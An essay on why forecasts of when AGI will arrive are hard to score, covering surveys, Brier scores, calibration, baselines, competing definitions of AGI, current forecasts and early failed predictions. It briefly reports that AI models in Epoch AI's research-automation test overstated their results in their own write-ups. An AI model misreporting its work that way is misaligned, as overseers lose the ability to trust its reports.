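# Why it is hard to forecast when AGI will arrive

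## What a timeline forecast claims and how it is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters have published many estimates, called timelines, of when it will arrive. These estimates differ by decades, partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

The podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured two people who disagree about timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, which means Erdil sees an even chance of it happening by then. These dates are thirteen years apart, but the two also gave odds on the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI systems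 speed up AI research until they outdo every human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. By Patel's account, both agreed that this is not a huge difference.

The same two people can look thirteen years apart or fairly close, partly because superintelligence and full automation are different events. The date 2040 also doesn't show that Erdil considers arrival within the next three years a serious possibility.

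### Where the dates come from

Some dates come from surveys of AI researchers. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each respondent gave three pairs of answers about a milestone, each a year and the probability of reaching it by then. Analysts then fit a smooth curve of probability against time to each person's answers and combine the curves into one (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

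Some timeline forecasts come from forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and compete on accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that ran for four months with 169 forecasters. Eighty were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, where the questions were mostly about near-term politics and economics.

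An engineering-based forecast starts from measurements of AI development. Some measurements describe training, especially how much compute (computing power) it uses. Training is the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Other measurements are results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Many newer benchmarks test AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor, rather than only replying as a plain chatbot does.

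These forecasts still depend partly on opinion. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relies heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In three months, Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because new measurements were published in which the time horizon seemed to be doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also made a judgement, cutting the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive.

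### Event, date and probability

Whatever its origin, a forecast that anyone can check has three parts: an event, a date and a probability.

The event needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found many that were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, for example, leaves unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. Some recent forecasts are still vague. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the State of AI Report, a widely read annual review, ended its October 2026 predictions with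 "AGI 2027" and did not define AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, gives a careful definition of AGI. It counts a commercially available system as AGI if the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also decides whether AGI has arrived, by more than half of its members agreeing that such a system exists. The panellists are therefore forecasting their own future votes.

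Without a date, a prediction can be proven right but never wrong, because the event might still happen later.

Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who gets half of all predictions right, which is a fine result if the forecaster claimed 50% confidence but a terrible one if they claimed 90%. Words such as "likely" are not much help in scoring a forecast, because people use them for very different odds.

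### What a median date leaves out

A full timeline forecast is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is the year when the curve reaches 50%, and it doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is by any other date. Two forecasters can share a median of 2050 while one gives AGI a 2% chance by 2028 and the other gives it 15%. If AGI arrived in 2028, the first would be much more surprised than the second.

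A headline year can leave out both a forecast's assumptions and its range of dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is a rough calculation, since the 80% and the 2050 may come from different experts, but it puts the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not somewhere after 2050.

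Readers also mistake the most likely year for the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, and many readers took the title as the date by which the group expected AGI. The group later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median.

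### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is then

(p − outcome)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
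|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens.

Squaring the error gives forecasters who care about their score a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the announced forecast, and it is zero when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

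The score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though. An event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten, and when it does, a forecaster who gave exactly the right odds scores 0.81. Skill shows only in the average over many questions, which is a problem for a one-off event like AGI.

### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. To check this, an analyst groups predictions by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true.

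*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) compares 743 predictions with what happened. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now named Coefficient Giving, had made them about their own grants. Of the predictions given a probability between 80% and 90%, 34 out of 41 came true, which is about right. Above 90%, only 5 out of 8 did. That suggests overconfidence, though eight is a small sample, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it too.

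Good calibration is compatible with knowing nothing useful. Prieto imagines a market in which individual stocks rise and fall while the total stays flat. A forecaster who gives every randomly chosen stock a 50% chance of rising next month will be perfectly calibrated and will never make any money. What is missing is resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. The Brier score covers both qualities. If b is the share of events that happened, then

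average score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

where the last term reflects how uncertain the questions were to begin with. The staff's average score was 0.217, with resolution of 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. They were honest about their uncertainty but could not do much to reduce it.

AGI forecasters who give wide, cautious probability distributions may likewise turn out to be well calibrated but still be of little help to anyone choosing between planning for 2030 and planning for 2060.

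### What "better than chance" could mean

A score means something only next to a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill. The skill score makes the comparison:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. The Open Philanthropy staff score 1 − 0.217/0.25, or about 0.13, against a baseline that always forecasts 50%.

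That comparison was fair because about half of the events they predicted happened. It would be misleading for rarer events. Suppose only 10% of the events in a set happen. Someone who knows only this can answer 10% every time and score 0.09 on average. A forecaster with a score of 0.12 then has a skill of 0.52 against the constant 50% and of −0.33 against the constant 10%. The first figure looks excellent, but the forecaster would have scored better by answering 10% every time.

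"Better than chance" can therefore mean several things, and in arguments about AGI people often fail to specify which.

The weakest baseline is a random guess. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", which has a 50% chance of being right on a question with two possible answers and a one-in-three chance on a question with three. For dates, the chance depends on the range of years the guess is drawn from. If the event happens within the next fifty years, a year picked uniformly at random from those fifty has a 20% chance of landing in the correct decade. If the range is a hundred years, the chance is 10%. Any claim to have beaten chance on dates needs to state the range and the margin of error allowed.

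A base rate is harder to beat. It is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. The class is fairly obvious for elections or grant renewals. But nobody has built AGI, so a forecaster has to use a different class, such as other technologies that people tried to predict or past years of AI research. Different classes give different rates, and forecasters have no rule for choosing the right one.

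The most demanding baseline, at least for measurable progress, is that the existing trend continues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a finding that the time horizon of leading AI agents, the length of the tasks they can handle, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On that trend, an AI that can handle one-hour tasks today will handle four-hour tasks in fourteen months. A more elaborate model shows skill only if it predicts better than this simple extrapolation, for example by predicting when the growth rate will change.

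An engineering-based forecast could easily be more accurate than a random date but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. It could also predict the trend perfectly and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, if the measured quantity is a poor guide to general ability.

A forecaster's score also depends on which questions they answer. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build an impressive record by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Comparing two forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions or were scored against the same baseline.

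### Why AGI forecasts have no scores yet

Nobody can measure the error in a predicted AGI date until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved AGI forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses, because it leaves no track record by which to choose between forecasters.

Parts of a timeline forecast can be scored before the rest. A curve of probability by year amounts to a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2025 or by the end of 2026. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, so a forecaster who gave that a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the question, while one who gave it 10% gets 0.01 (lower is better). The first forecaster gave a 50% chance to what happened and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of 1.8. That should move an observer somewhat, but it is nowhere near enough to dismiss the first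 forecaster's whole approach. The result would count much more heavily against a forecaster who had said 95%.

Until AGI arrives, these early scores favor whoever gave the lowest probabilities, because every question that comes due resolves as "no". Someone who insists that AGI is impossible has a perfect score and will keep it until AGI arrives. The yearly questions also don't count as many separate tests, because they all concern the same event.

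Forecasters can collect scores faster on shorter-term questions, such as what result the best AI will get on a given benchmark by December. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most people have recently underestimated progress on such questions. Forecasters' scores on these questions are the best available evidence of who understands AI progress. But Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to a distant and loosely defined one.

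In a prominent prediction from March 2025, the AI company Anthropic wrote that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The prediction gives a date range but no probability, so a judge can at most mark it right or wrong, and must first decide how powerful a system has to be to count.

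## Definitions of AGI and how far the date depends on them

Some forecasters would count an AI as AGI if it matched an ordinary person at desk work. Others would require it to outperform every human worker at every job. Many years could separate the two, so a forecast date for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

Early definitions of AGI were in some ways more demanding than most current ones. *AGI*, a short overview by the AI-testing organisation METR, quotes a 1997 definition that required AGI to rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes how later definitions dropped physical tasks. Once it was obvious that machines would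 keep struggling to handle objects, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The comparison with the brain has also become less common. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, succeeds without learning as people do, which suggests that AGI doesn't need brain-like processes. AGI is easier to reach without these requirements, so forecasts made in 1997 and 2026 may not refer to the same event.

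### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. Measuring work by hours could give a different answer from measuring it by wages, and both measures would include a lot of physical work.

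The vagueness mattered because, for years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The two companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information later described, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

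Profit is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how much of that work a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that is very good at advertising and nothing else, and a system that matched people at everything might earn much less if several competitors sold equally good ones.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first.

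Under the current terms, dated 27 April 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had previously tried using a profit figure and a panel of judges to determine when AGI had arrived. OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement, which uses calendar dates instead, gives both companies greater predictability.

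### Definitions that compare AI with people

Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, treat AGI as a matter of degree. Above a level for no AI at all, they set out five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
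| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rates narrow systems separately from general ones. It classes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a superhuman narrow system, and ChatGPT as only an emerging general one. It uses a separate scale for autonomy, because a very capable system may still work only under close supervision. Forecasters who use this scheme have to say which level they mean, because "Competent AGI by 2030" is a much more modest prediction than "Virtuoso AGI by 2030".

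*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built up from decades of test results. The paper adapts tests designed for people and gives each area a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with especially poor results in long-term memory.

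An average score can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth, storing new memories, would score 90%. It might be useless in most jobs, because it would retain nothing from one day to the next.

Such gaps decide whether a system counts as AGI under the definition used by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg also proposes a test. A system must first pass a wide set of ordinary cognitive tasks. Teams of people then get months to look for weak points, with full access to every detail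 of the system, and it passes if they find none. The search is a sensible addition because developers can train a system to do well on tasks they know in advance.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, sets a standard closer to Legg's full AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that he has proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

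The outcome of that test would be fairly easy to recognise, but the test is hard to run. Developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data, and far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model normally trains on. A failure might therefore show only that the system had too little training data. Nearly every human would fail too, so it can't be a test of ordinary human ability. Passing would also not establish the full range of abilities that Hassabis asks for, because a brilliant physicist may be bad at other tasks, such as organising a conference.

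### Metaculus's four tests

Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same questions, defines AGI as a single system that can pass four tests. It must pass as a person in a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must control a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with no subject below 75%. Finally, it must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

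Sarma and colleagues consider Metaculus's tests a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. They think forecasting sites tend to produce early dates because a question with checkable criteria has to be narrower than the idea behind it. The exam does seem to be a low bar, since several leading models already scored above 86% on it in 2024. But the model car test seems harder to meet than most current definitions, which leave out physical skills. An AI could outperform every office worker in the world and still fail it.

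### Current dates beside their definitions

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which exists when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Every member of the group expects it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The group's estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

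In the interview that The Decoder covered, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. By November 2026 he had provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI to 65% before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, or about 2028 or 2029. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

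| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that handles the cognitive tasks most people perform | 65% before 2028 |
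| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | Median about 2033 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 |
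| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement, because forecasts for harder events aren't consistently later than forecasts for easier ones. The most confident member of the AI Futures Project gives a 65% chance to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and Legg gives the same chance to a system that can do what most people can do. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is 76 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' median for a milestone with almost the same name.

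People can also give similar dates while meaning different things by AGI. Legg and Hassabis, who helped found the same company, both talk about AGI before the end of the decade. But Hassabis's definition resembles Legg's full AGI, which would arrive in about 2031 to 2034 by Legg's earlier estimate. Kanchwala gives another example. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years. Hassabis's range is also two to three years, but it starts 21 months later and is for a different target.

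Some forecasts give a date for the invention of AGI, and others give a date for its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In American factories, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI may be shorter. But Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself.

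People who worry about losing control of AI may care about a different date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says "timelines" can mean the time until AI has taken over AI research or the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Both could come well before any large change in employment. Policy advice also varied dramatically among participants in wargames held in 2024, depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, according to Sarma and colleagues.

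### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked about two milestones that sound nearly identical. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, 69 years later.

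This gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for full automation by saying that it also requires economic deployment. However, the question was about what machines could do, not when employers would use them. A better defence of the later date is that a job is more than its tasks, because somebody has to decide what to do next, deal with the unexpected and take responsibility when things go wrong. But a respondent who took "every task" literally would have counted those as tasks too.

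More likely, many respondents had no settled date in mind and were reacting to the wording. "Task" suggests a short, well-defined piece of work, which AI already does well, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon or a head teacher. If so, neither 2047 nor 2116 reliably reflects what AI researchers believe.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that the framing of the question shifts forecast dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. For instance, researchers can ask for the probability of AGI by a given year, or for the year by which AGI reaches a given probability. Someone with a firm view would give answers that fit the same probability curve in both cases. The shift from framing is larger than the gap between many of the forecasts people argue about, such as Metaculus's 2033 and Erdil's 2040.

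Even the label HLMI has had more than one meaning. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better than any worker, so anyone comparing HLMI dates across surveys has to check which definition the respondents saw.

### The expert panel's 2050

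The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answered in April and May 2026. It holds only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%, so the overall median is later. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional one of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between them gives

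2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) = 2057.5

The unconditional median is therefore closer to 2057. This estimate is rough, and if the real curve flattens out over those fifteen years, it would cross 50% somewhat earlier. The superforecasters' unconditional median is also later than their headline year of 2047, because 2047 is their median if AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance.

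The panel decides by majority whether AGI has arrived, so a forecaster has to predict both when AGI will exist and when most panellists will accept that it does. Nobody is likely to test an AI in every non-physical occupation, so panellists will have to judge partly from impressions. They might be slow to accept a system that meets the definition, or an impressive product launch might persuade them too soon.

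The institute's definition, unlike many, compares AI with professionals as they performed in a fixed year, 2025, so the bar won't rise as people get better at their jobs with the help of AI. The main definition sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals and at 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. But a footnote sets a higher human standard and a vaguer share of tasks, requiring AI to beat "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

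LEAP's reliance on its own panel drew criticism in late 2025 over a different question. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. It reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, it isn't clear whether someone should answer 100% or 51% if they think there is a 51% chance that progress will be so explosive that every panellist chooses "rapid".

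The institute accepted this and reworded its report, which now gives the 23% as the expected share of panellists. A co-author defended panel judgements in general, arguing that they make it possible to reward accuracy on questions that no ordinary measurement can settle, and added that LEAP includes many other questions with more objective answers.

The mistake about vote shares doesn't carry over to the AGI question, which asks for the probability of a majority. But the exchange also showed that people can interpret the same paragraph very differently, and that problem does carry over. One critic read the "slow" scenario as AGI or something close to it, whereas the institute had heard from people who thought AI had already reached that scenario. LEAP's definition of AGI is more precise, but panellists will still have to interpret it when they vote.

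In an earlier survey, from 2023, the institute found that how a question was presented had a much larger effect on estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning. People find tiny probabilities especially hard to express, so answers about AGI are unlikely to vary nearly as much.

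### Which definitions current systems meet

The AI systems of late 2026 are a useful test of these definitions because their abilities are so uneven. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis in November. A month earlier, leading models did badly on a task that many human researchers can do.

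*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes that test, which the research group Epoch AI designed to see whether an AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose models that had never seen the paper on this method and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. It then compared the improvement from each model's invention with that from the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

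These results, which Owen and Bye call early, come from one task and a comparison with one human method. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task. AI can also greatly speed up research without being able to do it alone. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Still, a company would not dismiss its human researchers for an AI that gets 15% of the way to one published idea, so the models in the test were not Superhuman AI Researchers.

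Current systems clearly meet the definition of Emerging AGI, which ChatGPT had reached by 2023. They arguably meet the definition of Competent AGI as well, which Morris and colleagues define as matching the median skilled adult on most, though not all, cognitive tasks. Current systems are far above that standard in mathematics and programming. Someone who predicted "Competent AGI by 2026" could reasonably argue that they were right.

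The OpenAI charter's definition is harder to meet. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and argues that today's models lack basic learning abilities that workers need. This weakness also lowers their score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, which includes long-term memory, and counts against them under LEAP's definition, which covers every non-physical occupation. Today's systems probably cannot assemble Metaculus's model car either. Erdil predicts only that by next year AI will control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

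Legg doesn't think minimal AGI has arrived either. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called it premature to declare AGI. The new institute, which Legg directs with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In their launch essay, the three directors write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon.

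Einstein had to work out what his new theory should explain as well as how to write it down. With the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann had already stated the problem, and VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Solving the hypothesis therefore seems to fall short of Hassabis's Einstein Test, though it may look close to a pass.

### Whether a vague target makes a forecast unfalsifiable

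One objection to AGI timelines is that a vague target makes them unfalsifiable, because no outcome would show them to be wrong. Suppose that in 2023 one person predicted AGI by the end of 2026 and another predicted that it would take much longer. The first can now point to the Riemann hypothesis, and the second can point to Epoch AI's test. Neither has to admit a mistake, because each can choose a definition after seeing the results. A sceptic can keep making the definition stricter whenever AI meets it, and an enthusiast can loosen it as the deadline approaches.

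In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer saw AGI as a moment in time and doubted that two people would agree on even the year it arrived. If he is right, two reasonable judges could disagree about whether a forecast of "AGI in 2027" had come true.

The objection works against forecasts that leave AGI undefined. It is much weaker against Metaculus's question, because a robot either assembles the model car or it doesn't, and only slightly stronger against LEAP's, because the institute can count the votes. But to be this clear, the questions depart from what most people mean by AGI, so a forecaster could be right about the model car and still be wrong about when AI will be able to replace an accountant.

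A shared definition would still leave a lot of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They give an example from a 2025 survey in which the event was unusually clear: AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. (The Riemann hypothesis is on the list.)

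Everyone at the AI Futures Project thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz uses their definition and has read the METR report that did most to change their minds, but puts the chance a little below 50%.

On Patel's podcast, Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly without more chips. Better AI would use the existing chips more efficiently for AI research, the research would produce still better AI, and a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in this, while Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not. They have the same event in mind but disagree about whether the feedback would be strong enough to keep going.

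## Failed predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the first computers, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. Sceptics often cite this history as a reason to dismiss current forecasts. Later retellings sometimes exaggerate what the early researchers said, so it helps to check their original statements before judging this argument.

### What the founders predicted

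The mathematician Alan Turing made one of the first dated predictions. Turing (1950) described an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that "in about fifty years' time" computers would play the game so well that a typical interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes. No computer could do this in 2000. Turing specified an event, a date and a threshold, which makes his prediction clearer than many recent ones. But the event is much easier to achieve than AGI, because a program could keep up a five-minute conversation without being able to do anybody's job.

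AI became a research field at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time. They were forecasting progress, not human-level AI, and "significant" is too vague to check whether they were right. The workshop still disappointed McCarthy, who said fifty years later that AI had turned out harder than the organisers thought.

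Herbert Simon presented *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) on 14 November 1957 and predicted that computers would reach several goals within ten years. A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics valued. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reproduces the list. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

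In 1960, Simon made his most quoted prediction, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services. This doesn't rule out human-level AI, because people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines do better, as long as the machines have a larger lead in other jobs. Simon may therefore have meant literally that machines could do everything. But the workplace he described for 1980, with people "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day work, doesn't sound like a world with AGI.

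Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes it hard to call this a failed prediction. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which puts the deadline in the 1990s.

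In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed an even more extreme prediction to Minsky, that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, or by 1978. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to roam the Moon for months when it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

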